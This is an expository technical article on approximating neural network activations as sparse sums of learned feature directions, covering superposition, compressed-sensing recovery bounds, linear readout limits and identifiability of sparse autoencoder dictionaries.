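# Approximating neural network activations as sparse sums of learned features, and where the approximation fails

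## The model: an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions

Sparse dictionary learning is a technique for describing the internal state of a neural network. At any one layer, that state is a long list of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have a meaning a person can name. The technique rewrites the list as a sum of a few pieces from a large standard set. Researchers hope each piece stands for one recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in Arabic script or the word "left" being a verb. The technique is part of interpretability research, the study of what trained networks compute and how. Researchers have used these sums to monitor networks for particular concepts and to edit the networks' behaviour.

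A network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a vector, computes a new one and passes it on. The vector a layer produces for one input is an *activation*, written x. In a language model the input is usually a token, a word or a fragment of one. If the layer has d neurons, x has d entries and is a point in a d-dimensional *activation space*.

Trained networks mostly do not give each property its own neuron, so one usually cannot interpret x by reading it entry by entry. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

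The alternative is to look for meaning along directions, which need not line up with any neuron. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one direction carried gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises from such cases to the idea that each property, or *feature*, has its own direction, and that these directions add up when several features are present. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

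### The formula and its conditions

Let f_i be a feature direction and a_i its *coefficient*, the strength with which that feature is present in x. The model is

x ≈ b + a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m,

or x ≈ b + Σ a_i f_i for short. The vector b is a fixed offset. The m directions together make up the *dictionary*. Offset and dictionary stay the same for every input, and only the coefficients change.

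Any d independent directions can express any vector in the space exactly, so the formula rules out almost nothing without further conditions. Most coefficients must be zero, so that an activation uses only k of the m directions, with k far below d. The dictionary is usually *overcomplete*, which means that m is larger than d. Each f_i has length 1, because otherwise one could double a direction and halve its coefficient without changing the sum, and the size of a coefficient would be meaningless. Most versions also require a_i ≥ 0, so that a property is either absent or present to some degree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "dictionary-learning hypothesis" for the claim that activations have this form, at least approximately.

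Notation varies between papers, and f is easy to misread. Bricken and colleagues write f_i for the coefficient and d_i for the direction, so their f is the a in the formula above. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses f for feature values, but uses d for the number of features and m for the number of dimensions.

### An example in the plane

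In an example with d = 2 and m = 3, the directions are three unit vectors at 120° to one another: f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and f_3 = (−0.5, −0.866). Here b = 0, and the activation is x = (0.9, 0.1), which points nearly along f_1.

The best one-term approximation of x is 0.9 f_1 = (0.9, 0). The *residual*, the activation minus its reconstruction, is (0, 0.1), and its squared length is 0.01. The squared length of x is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so one term leaves 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, of the squared length unaccounted for. Two terms fit x exactly, since 0.958 f_1 + 0.115 f_2 = (0.9, 0.1) up to rounding. The coefficient on f_1 rises from 0.9 to 0.958 to offset the negative component of f_2 along f_1.

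If all three coefficients can be non-zero, they are no longer unique. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same number to every coefficient doesn't change the sum. For example, (0.958, 0.115, 0) and (1.058, 0.215, 0.1) give the same x, as do infinitely many others. If coefficients can be negative, 0.842 f_1 − 0.115 f_3 is another exact answer with two terms. The coefficients are unique only if we require both that at most two are non-zero and that none is negative.

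*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle with the labels red, green and blue. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane. Allowing at most two nonzero values removes the ambiguity, but it also excludes salmon and white, which need all three. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about the data, and the code cannot represent data that violate it.

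### Superposition

Three features in two dimensions are a small case of *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues define as representing more features than there are dimensions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. Any further feature needs a direction that overlaps with some of the others, and this overlap causes *interference*, where the presence of one feature adds a false signal to the reading of another.

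In the triangle example, we might try to measure how much of f_2 is in x by taking the dot product of the two vectors. For x = (0.9, 0.1), this gives −0.363, although the true coefficient is 0.115. The large amount of f_1 in x adds a negative term that outweighs the contribution from f_2, so a plain dot product with each direction does not recover the coefficients. Directions 120° apart overlap heavily, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions a great many directions can be almost perpendicular, which makes each false signal smaller.

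Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate the remaining interference if its features are sparse, because rarely present features seldom occur together. They tested this by training small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

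A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles in two dimensions, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of superposition, which requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still read every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

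### Measuring sparsity and fit

Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does. The first, *L0*, is the number of non-zero coefficients for one activation, or the average of that number over many activations. A lower L0 means a sparser sum. Confusingly, mathematicians also call this count the "sparsity" of a vector, so a sparser vector has a lower sparsity.

The other number measures error. Let x̂ be the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation over the data set. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is

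FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

and *explained variance* is 1 − FVU. An FVU of 0 is a perfect fit, and an FVU of 1 is no better than answering every time with the average activation. The 1.2% in the plane is the same kind of ratio for a single vector, with the average taken as zero. Dividing by the variance makes the number independent of the units of x. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 instead of raw error for exactly this reason, since raw error grows and shrinks with the scale of the activations.

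Even an explained variance that close to 1 means little unless we know how the variance is spread across directions. In some networks a few activations are enormous, so up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a dictionary that explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside that direction. When all the other directions together hold only about 0.1% of the variance, missing a third of it lowers the total explained by only about 0.03 percentage points.

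### From image patches to language models

The formula is much older than its use on language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used it to study why cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small edges at particular angles. They conjectured that a natural image can be described with only a few descriptors out of a large set. They cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and had an algorithm search for 192 patterns whose weighted sums came close to the patches while most weights stayed near zero. The algorithm found small, oriented edges at several scales, much like those the cells respond to. The remaining error was 10% of the image variance, an FVU of 0.10 in today's terms. The algorithm also found the correct components when they ran it on artificial images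 built from known ones.

The 192 patterns were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. A longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), focuses mainly on the overcomplete case. It points out that when directions overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones needed for a given input, so the coefficients are no longer a purely linear function of that input. This is the same difficulty that made the dot product fail in the plane.

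Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They wrote each 300-entry word vector as a weighted sum of at most 5 out of about 2,000 unit vectors, which they named "atoms of discourse". There are some 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms from that many. For the word "tie", one atom lies near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another near "wires" and "cables". A fifth, near "operatic" and "soprano", is an error, and Arora and colleagues say the last atom or two are often wrong. Allowing more atoms per word made this worse, because the additional coefficients were too small to tell from noise. Most coefficients came out non-negative even though the method didn't require it. They think this is probably because the topics under discussion explain a word's appearance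 better than absent topics do.

Arora and colleagues also had a theory of what the coefficients mean. They predicted that the vector of an ambiguous word would be the average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the vectors. With ten merged pairs, the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted ones (1 means the same direction). With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

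A word vector of this kind is the same in every sentence, but the activations inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, depend on context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) applied the formula to these activations. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of the language model BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, because each layer adds its contribution to the output of earlier layers. One direction tracked "left" as a verb. Its coefficient did not separate "he left" from "left hand" in the input layer, but by layer 4 it separated them almost completely. A simple classifier using only this coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained to tag parts of speech.

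In 2023 two groups replaced the slow search for coefficients with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to turn activations into sparse coefficients and to reconstruct the activations from them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues worked mainly on two Pythia models, with activations of 512 and 1,024 entries. Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with a single layer, the simplest language model that, in their words, "we profoundly don't understand". They collected 8 billion activations from its 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 features per neuron. In their detailed analysis, they mostly studied a dictionary with 4,096 features.

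Bricken and colleagues also asked whether the features in such a dictionary are what a network is made of in some fundamental sense, or just a convenient description after the fact. They don't settle the question, but they lean slightly towards the first view because a second network with a different random starting point yielded similar features.

### Three claims

Much of the disagreement about these methods comes from confusing three claims. The first, *reconstruction*, is that the sum is close to x. The second, *recovery*, is that the learned directions and coefficients match the ones the activation was built from. The third, *use*, is that the later layers of the network respond to those features when they compute the output.

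Good reconstruction alone is easy to achieve. If the dictionary contains every activation scaled to length 1, each activation is its own direction times its own length. L0 is then 1 and the FVU is 0, but the dictionary is just a list of the data. At the other extreme, d independent directions give a perfect fit with L0 = d, provided that coefficients may be negative. A good fit is informative only between these extremes, when k is far below d and m is far below the number of activations, so that each direction has to be used for many activations. For this reason, Arora and colleagues kept the number of atoms well below the number of words. The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has about 61,000 training activations for every feature, which rules out memorisation.

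An accurate, sparse reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary contains the true features. Cunningham and colleagues define recovery by supposing that activations are sparse sums of unknown true directions g_j. For every g_j, the dictionary should then contain some f_k that is nearly equal to it. In the plane, suppose the true features f_1 and f_2 always occurred together and with equal strength. The single direction f_1 + f_2, which also has length 1, would reconstruct their joint contribution exactly with one term instead of two, but the dictionary would contain neither true feature. Recovery can also fail in less contrived cases. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an SAE that explained about 67% of the variance in synthetic data built from 3,200 known features but found only 3 of them. Nobody has the list of true directions for a real language model, so we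 can check recovery directly only on artificial data.

Showing that the network uses a feature requires another kind of evidence. An SAE is trained only on activations, and Bricken and colleagues warn that its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in what the network does. Even if the network behaves normally when x is replaced by its reconstruction, this does not show that it uses the features, because the list-of-data dictionary would pass the same test perfectly on its own data. Shi and colleagues propose a scale of six levels of evidence, in which identifying a direction, substituting the reconstruction and intervening on a single feature are separate steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Bricken and colleagues intervened on a feature that is active almost only on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training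 tokens. When they set its coefficient to zero and ran the rest of the network, the predictions for Arabic characters got worse, while the prediction of a full stop in the same passage improved.

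## How many features fit, and when they can be read back

Recovery involves two separate problems, finding the directions and finding the coefficients. Suppose we already know the true directions f_1, …, f_m and need only the coefficients. We can also subtract the offset b from x in advance, so that x = Σ a_i f_i. This is a system of d equations, one for each entry of x, in m unknowns. When m is larger than d and the directions span the space, this system has infinitely many solutions.

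Sparsity can make the code unique. If we knew which k coefficients were non-zero, we would have d equations in only k unknowns, which is more than enough. We don't know which they are, so two different sparse codes might still produce the same x. If two different codes with at most k non-zero entries each do this, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and gives a weighted sum of directions equal to the zero vector. Those directions are therefore linearly dependent. If the dictionary contains no linearly dependent set of 2k or fewer directions, at most one k-sparse code fits any given x.

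### Three measures of a dictionary

Compressed sensing is the study of when a sparse vector can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. It offers several ways to check a dictionary for sets of directions that could prevent recovery. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. By the argument above, every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k.

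The triangle in the plane has spark 3, because no two of its directions are parallel but all three add up to zero. So the condition 3 > 2k holds only for k = 1, which is why the activation (0.9, 0.1) had more than one exact two-term code until we ruled out negative coefficients. The spark does not depend on the signs of the coefficients.

If the directions are drawn at random, any d of them are independent with probability 1, so the spark is d + 1 and codes are unique up to k = d/2, which is a generous limit. But finding the spark of a particular dictionary means searching through its subsets, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. The spark also reflects only exact cancellation. Directions that almost cancel still count as independent, even though a tiny error in x could then turn one code into a very different one.

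*Mutual coherence*, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute dot product between two different directions, |f_i · f_j|, when all directions have length 1. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used it to bound the spark from below. Take any p directions and write their dot products in a p × p table. The diagonal entries are 1, and each row has p − 1 other entries of size at most μ. If (p − 1)μ is less than 1, the diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row, and a standard theorem then implies that the p directions are independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code is unique if

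k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the triangle, μ is 0.5, so the limit is 1.5, the same as the limit from the spark. In larger dictionaries, the two limits usually differ widely.

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews two fast methods that find it when it is sparse enough, specifically when k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2. *Basis pursuit* uses linear programming to find the exact solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, Σ|a_i|. *Orthogonal matching pursuit* repeatedly adds the direction that most reduces the remaining error, refitting all the chosen coefficients after each step.

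This guarantee is very conservative because it is calculated as if every pair of directions overlapped as much as the worst pair. For any m directions in d dimensions, μ is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). When m is much larger than d, this bound is close to 1/√d, so the guarantee covers at most about √d/2 active features.

Bruckstein and colleagues measured the gap with 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.424, so the theorem covered only codes with one non-zero coefficient. They then generated 100 random codes of each size and ran both methods on the resulting vectors. Both recovered the codes with up to 26 non-zero coefficients. The spark of this dictionary is 101, so codes are unique up to 50 non-zero coefficients, and the methods began to fail well below that limit.

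Candès and Tao introduced a third measure, which covers larger groups of directions and inexact data. A dictionary has the *restricted isometry property* of order k with constant δ if, for every choice of k directions, the singular values of the matrix they form lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Turning a k-sparse code into an activation then multiplies its length by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The useful order is again 2k, because the difference of two k-sparse codes has up to 2k nonzero entries. With δ = 0.41 at order 2k, activations from two different k-sparse codes are at least 0.59 times as far apart as the codes. Basis pursuit then finds every k-sparse code exactly, and a version that tolerates error comes close to the right code when x contains noise. Real activations match a sparse sum only approximately, so the result for noisy data is the one that applies to them. Random directions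 have the property with high probability if k is below some fraction of d that depends on m/d.

For random directions, a sharper result also holds for typical codes. When m is much larger than d and both are large, basis pursuit almost always succeeds if k is a bit below d/(2 ln(m/d)) and almost always fails if k is a bit above it. Because this threshold depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, a dictionary can grow greatly before the number of features that can be active at once has to fall by much.

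### Storing a feature and reading it

Basis pursuit is elaborate, and it is not obvious that a network could do anything like it between one layer and the next. A neuron in the next layer just takes the dot product of x with its weight vector, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representation makes features "linearly accessible", meaning that a neuron can pick one out in this single step.

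In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (February 2026) show that linear representation does not imply linear accessibility. They define *linear representation* as the claim that x = Σ a_i f_i. *Linear accessibility* is the further claim that each feature has a probe vector p_i whose dot product with x is within some tolerance ε of a_i. They require this to hold for every code with at most k non-zero coefficients between −1 and 1, so that every feature can be read accurately whichever k features are active.

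The number of dimensions needed depends on the decoder. If the decoder can be any procedure, a result from compressed sensing shows that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. If it must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. These bounds omit constant factors, which in the linear case depend on ε. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d under either kind of decoder. But doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions a linear decoder needs, compared with roughly doubling them for a non-linear one.

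The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses each direction as its own probe. The dot product of f_i with x is then

f_i · x = a_i + Σ a_j (f_i · f_j),

where the sum runs over the other active features and is the interference. If every overlap f_i · f_j is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε. It remains to find directions that overlap so little. Garg and colleagues fill each direction with random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps are small at once if d is somewhat more than (4/μ²) ln m. Setting μ = ε/k gives the bound. The square comes from a mismatch of rates: the allowed overlap shrinks as 1/k, while random overlaps shrink only as 1/√d.

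A proof of the lower bound has to consider how each probe overlaps with the directions of other features. Showing that a crowded space must contain feature directions that overlap heavily isn't enough, because a probe need not point along its own feature. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that overlap. If the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy direction and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat direction, both readings are perfect.

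The proof therefore uses the m × m table of dot products p_i · f_j. Its diagonal entries must lie within ε of 1, and its rank is at most d because the vectors p_i and f_j have d entries each. Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, the off-diagonal entries can't all be small, and this holds for every sufficiently large subset of the features as well as for the full set. Any group of m/(4k + 1) features must then contain a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than ε/k.

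The next step uses a graph with a line between every two features that interfere this much. Since no large group of features is free of lines, Turán's theorem, a classical result in graph theory, implies that the graph has many lines. Some probe must then respond too strongly to at least 2k other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. If exactly k features with same-sign responses are active, the probe's output exceeds ε in magnitude even though its own feature is absent, which contradicts the requirement.

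Adding a bias and a non-linear function after the dot product does not help, at least for features that are simply on or off. If a rising function such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) separates present from absent, then the dot product must already be higher in every "present" case than in every "absent" one. A threshold on the dot product would therefore separate them equally well, and Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for such thresholds. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder reads features in one step this way, so the limit applies to it too.

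Because probes can be chosen freely, an accurate linear reading does not by itself prove that the probe shows where the feature is stored. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions nearly coincide, all the probes nearly coincide, and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature, yet every reading is accurate. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors, then add a large multiple of one common vector to all the directions and a large multiple of a different common vector to all the probes. The two common vectors are almost perpendicular to each other, so they barely affect the readings. This construction requires long vectors, because if the directions and probes all have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must point nearly along its own feature, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

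### From every combination to most of them

The quadratic cost comes from the demand that every combination of k features be readable, including the one an adversary would pick. A network that sees mostly ordinary text might get by with less. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a preprint from September, works out how much less. One fixes a set of k active features in advance, then draws the directions uniformly at random and independently of the coefficients, which may have any size up to 1. Without noise, reading every feature with its own direction gives errors below ε for all m features at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

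d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The dependence on k is now linear because the overlaps have random signs, so k contributions of typical size 1/√d mostly cancel and add up to about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Vompa also allows for noise in the activation, which leaves less room for error from interference. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at a time, a Gaussian approximation of the interference closely predicted the failure rate where failures were rare.

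Vompa's result is consistent with the lower bound because it allows exceptions. In a dictionary drawn once and then kept fixed, some combinations of features will still fail badly, but in a typical dictionary only a small share do. Whether these exceptions matter depends on which combinations occur. The theorem assumes that the features' directions are independent of which features appear together. In a trained network, related features may well have similar directions, and then their overlaps might not cancel. Vompa describes the connection to how language models work as speculative.

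### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

The formulas are easier to compare with specific numbers. Let d = 4,096, with m = 1,000,000 random directions and k = 64 active features, each with coefficient 1. A typical overlap between two directions is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest overlap among the roughly 500 billion pairs will be about seven times that, so μ is about 0.11. The table gives the largest number of active features for which each result applies.

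| Result | What it promises | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | Every sparse code is unique | 2,048 |
| Typical-case threshold in Bruckstein and colleagues | Basis pursuit finds nearly all random codes | about 370 |
| Bound by Vompa | All linear readings are within 0.5, with 99% probability | 26 |
| Coherence | Basis pursuit finds every sparse code | 5 |
| Overlap argument of Garg and colleagues | All linear readings are within 0.5, for every sparse code | 4 |

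With 64 active features, a non-linear decoder is well within its limits, since k ln(m/k) is about 620, well under 4,096, and 64 is far below the threshold of 370. The coherence guarantee, however, covers only up to about five active features. Better directions could raise that to at most 32, even at the lowest coherence that the general bound allows.

A linear reading of the same activation is in between. For an inactive feature, the dot product f_i · x is entirely interference from the 64 active features. Each contributes about 1/64 with a random sign, so the total has a standard deviation of √64/64 = 0.125. If we count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, an inactive feature passes only when its reading is more than four standard deviations above zero. This happens for about one in 31,600 inactive features, and there are almost a million of them, so about 32 pass. The 64 active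 features read 1 give or take 0.124, so nearly all of them pass too. The resulting list has about 96 features, a third of which are inactive.

A threshold above 0.5 works better because inactive features far outnumber active ones. At 0.6, fewer than one inactive feature passes on average, and the reading misses an active feature in about 4% of activations. When all coefficients equal 1, a linear reading with a well-chosen threshold therefore works quite well, although Vompa's bound requires about 9,800 dimensions to guarantee errors below 0.5. The bound is conservative, and it also requires all million readings to be accurate.

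Active features are harder to identify when their coefficients are unequal. To detect a feature with coefficient 0.3 when the other active features have coefficient 1, we would have to lower the threshold to about 0.3, and roughly 8,000 inactive features would then pass too. Thresholding a linear reading can therefore identify the strong features in an activation even when it is useless for the weak ones.

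Interference is much larger in the worst case, when the 64 active features are the ones whose directions overlap most with that of an inactive feature. Their overlaps average about 0.064 and all have the same sign, so the inactive feature has a reading of about 4, four times that of an active one. To rule out such false readings above 0.5 for every combination of active features, the random construction of Garg and colleagues would need about 900,000 dimensions. Although capacity grows exponentially with dimension, a linear readout that must work in the worst case therefore still needs nearly one dimension per feature under this construction at k = 64 and a million features.

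### Do trained networks use the room?

The directions discussed so far were random or specially built. The existence of such a dictionary doesn't mean that training will find one, or that a network would benefit from it. The idea that networks store features this way predates the work of Elhage and colleagues, but they knew of no earlier work that had demonstrated it unambiguously. Their toy models, which packed five features into a plane in the experiment described earlier, are the main source of the claim.

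Each model multiplies a vector of feature values by a matrix W to get a shorter vector, then estimates the original values by multiplying by the transpose of W, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. The columns of W are the feature directions, and each direction also serves as the probe for its feature. Every feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

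With 20 features and five dimensions, the model without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, beginning with the less important ones. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

The ReLU is decisive here, even though Garg and colleagues prove that it adds essentially no capacity, because the two results use different standards. Garg and colleagues ask whether each reading is within a tolerance, whereas the toy models are scored on the squared error summed over all features. In the case with a million features, interference of 0.125 is tolerable in any single reading, but its square summed over a million readings comes to about 15,600. Answering zero for every feature would give an error of only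 64, so the unfiltered linear reading does very badly by this standard. Setting every reading below 0.5 to zero reduces the linear reading's error to about 10. A ReLU with a negative bias filters in much the same way, and Elhage and colleagues found that their models learned such biases to cut off small positive interference. When only one feature is active, negative interference adds no error, because the ReLU removes it.

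The smallest version has two features and one dimension. The model can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, +1 and −1, so they cancel when both are present. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features and trained ten models for each setting. The solution changed abruptly from one option to the other, and a calculation of the loss for each option predicted such a jump.

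In a larger experiment, 400 equally important features shared 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself, and the fractions clustered at particular values. Features in opposite pairs had 1/2 each, those in triangles 2/3, those in tetrahedra 3/4 and those in pentagons 2/5. The models had split their space into small perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own group. With random directions, every feature interferes slightly with every other. Small groups make it less likely that several interfering features are active at once.

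These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and the network has a non-linearity to filter out interference. They are weaker evidence about how much superposition occurs. The densest arrangement Elhage and colleagues name is a square antiprism, which uses 3/8 of a dimension per feature. It holds fewer than three features per dimension, compared with 244 in the million-feature case. The features in the main experiments were also independent, which features in language surely are not. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the tidy geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

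## When the directions themselves can be learned

In a real network, we don't know the directions in advance, so we must infer both the dictionary and the coefficients from a collection of activations. Let X be the d × N matrix whose columns are the N activations, F the d × m matrix whose columns are the unknown directions, and A the m × N matrix of unknown coefficients, with one column per activation. If the sparse sum is exact, then X = FA, and the task is to factor X into F and A.

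The split into F and A is never unique. For any invertible m × m matrix M, the dictionary FM with the coefficients M⁻¹A gives the same product. Sparsity rules out most choices of M because they fill the coefficient matrix with non-zero entries, but an M that only reorders or rescales the directions leaves the coefficients just as sparse. Requiring unit-length directions and non-negative coefficients fixes the scale but not the order, so feature 17 in one dictionary may be feature 4,012 in another. Recovery can therefore only mean finding the right set of directions, in any order. The harder question is whether a dictionary with different directions can fit the same activations with equally sparse coefficients.

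### When a perfect fit implies recovery

*When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data From Subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2015) gives conditions under which exact reconstruction implies recovery of the true dictionary. The spark of the true dictionary must exceed 2k, as it must when the directions are known. The data must also include k + 1 activations for every combination of k features, with randomly drawn coefficients. Then, with probability 1, any dictionary of m directions that fits all the activations exactly with k-sparse codes is the true one, up to order and scale.

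All activations built from the same k features lie in one k-dimensional subspace. Because the coefficients are random and the spark is high, k + 1 activations share such a subspace only if they all use the same combination of features. A rival dictionary has as many combinations as the true one, and each can fit at most k + 1 activations. To fit them all, every rival combination must fit exactly k + 1, all from a single true combination. The two dictionaries therefore have the same subspaces. These subspaces determine the directions, because the ones that contain f_1 have only the line through f_1 in common.

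The requirement on the data is easy to overlook. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states an exact-recovery theorem that assumes a spark above 2k but no minimum number of activations. The theorem cannot hold without a minimum, because if there is only one activation, a single latent (the SAE term for one coefficient slot and its direction) pointing along it fits it perfectly. With 100 features and five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations, and the guarantee needs six activations for each, or about 450 million. With a million features and 64 active, there are about 10²⁹⁵ combinations, which no data set could cover. Covering every combination is sufficient but not always necessary, because far fewer subspaces may be enough to isolate each direction.

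### Two features that always occur together

If features 1 and 2 always occur together, every subspace that contains f_1 also contains f_2. The intersection of these subspaces is then at least a plane, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it to a line. If the two strengths are always equal, a single direction can replace both, as the first section explained. If the strengths vary, one direction is not enough, but two wrong directions can still fit the data.

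In one example, the true directions are f_1 = (1, 0) and f_2 = (0, 1), and both features are always present, with strengths between 0.5 and 1. The directions g_1 = (2, 1)/√5 and g_2 = (1, 2)/√5 are each about 27° from the corresponding true direction. Every activation is an exact non-negative sum of g_1 and g_2, so the error and L0 are the same for both dictionaries. For example, (0.9, 0.6) is 0.894 g_1 + 0.224 g_2. These coefficients add up to 1.118, whereas the true ones add up to 1.5, and the sum is about 25% smaller for every activation in this example. A method that favors a small sum of coefficients, as basis pursuit does, would therefore choose the wrong dictionary.

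Activations in which the features occur separately distinguish the true dictionary from the wrong pair. For example, the true dictionary fits (0.7, 0), which contains only f_1, with one term, while the wrong pair needs a negative coefficient to fit it.

### Guarantees with fewer activations

*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2010) replaces the count of combinations with a random model of the coefficients, in which each coefficient is independently non-zero with a fixed probability and then has a Gaussian value. It shows that if the directions form a basis with low enough coherence, and N is at least a constant times d log d, then with high probability the true factorisation is a local minimum of the sum of absolute coefficients among all exact factorisations. This small N is enough because the coefficients are independent, so each feature soon appears in many different combinations.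 The result does not cover superposition, because a basis has only d directions. Also, a local minimum is useful only if the search starts close enough to it.

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives an algorithm for the same case, m = d. Each row of A lists one feature's coefficients across all activations. If F is invertible, these rows are weighted sums of the rows of X. Mixing two features' rows fills in zeros, so the rows of A are the sparsest ones that such sums can produce. The algorithm searches for them by linear programming, and provably finds them with high probability when at most on the order of √d features are active at a time. This approach fails for m > d, because weighted sums of the entries of x then cannot give every coefficient exactly.

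*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) gives an algorithm for learning overcomplete dictionaries. If all directions are almost perpendicular, two activations that share no feature have a dot product near zero, so a large dot product suggests a shared feature. The algorithm uses these dot products to group activations into overlapping clusters, one per feature, and estimates a direction from each cluster. The guarantee requires k to stay somewhat below √d, or lower still if coherence is high. It also requires features to be close to independent, because two features that always occur together would produce the same cluster.

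### What the theorems about SAEs prove

These guarantees allow the method to choose any sparse code, but an SAE's encoder must compute the code in a single step. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no bias and no sparsity penalty, where the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix. The analysis assumes that the true coefficients are independent, identically distributed and non-negative, and that each is zero with probability S.

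Their first theorem concerns features arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. By the theorem, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error if the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, but the coefficients can still be wrong. In the triangle, the encoder turns true coefficients of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing.

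The encoder is only part of the problem. Three-term codes in the triangle are not unique, and the activation x also equals 0.4 f_1 + 0.2 f_2. But the encoder doesn't find this two-term code either, and its reconstruction leaves out a quarter of the squared length of x.

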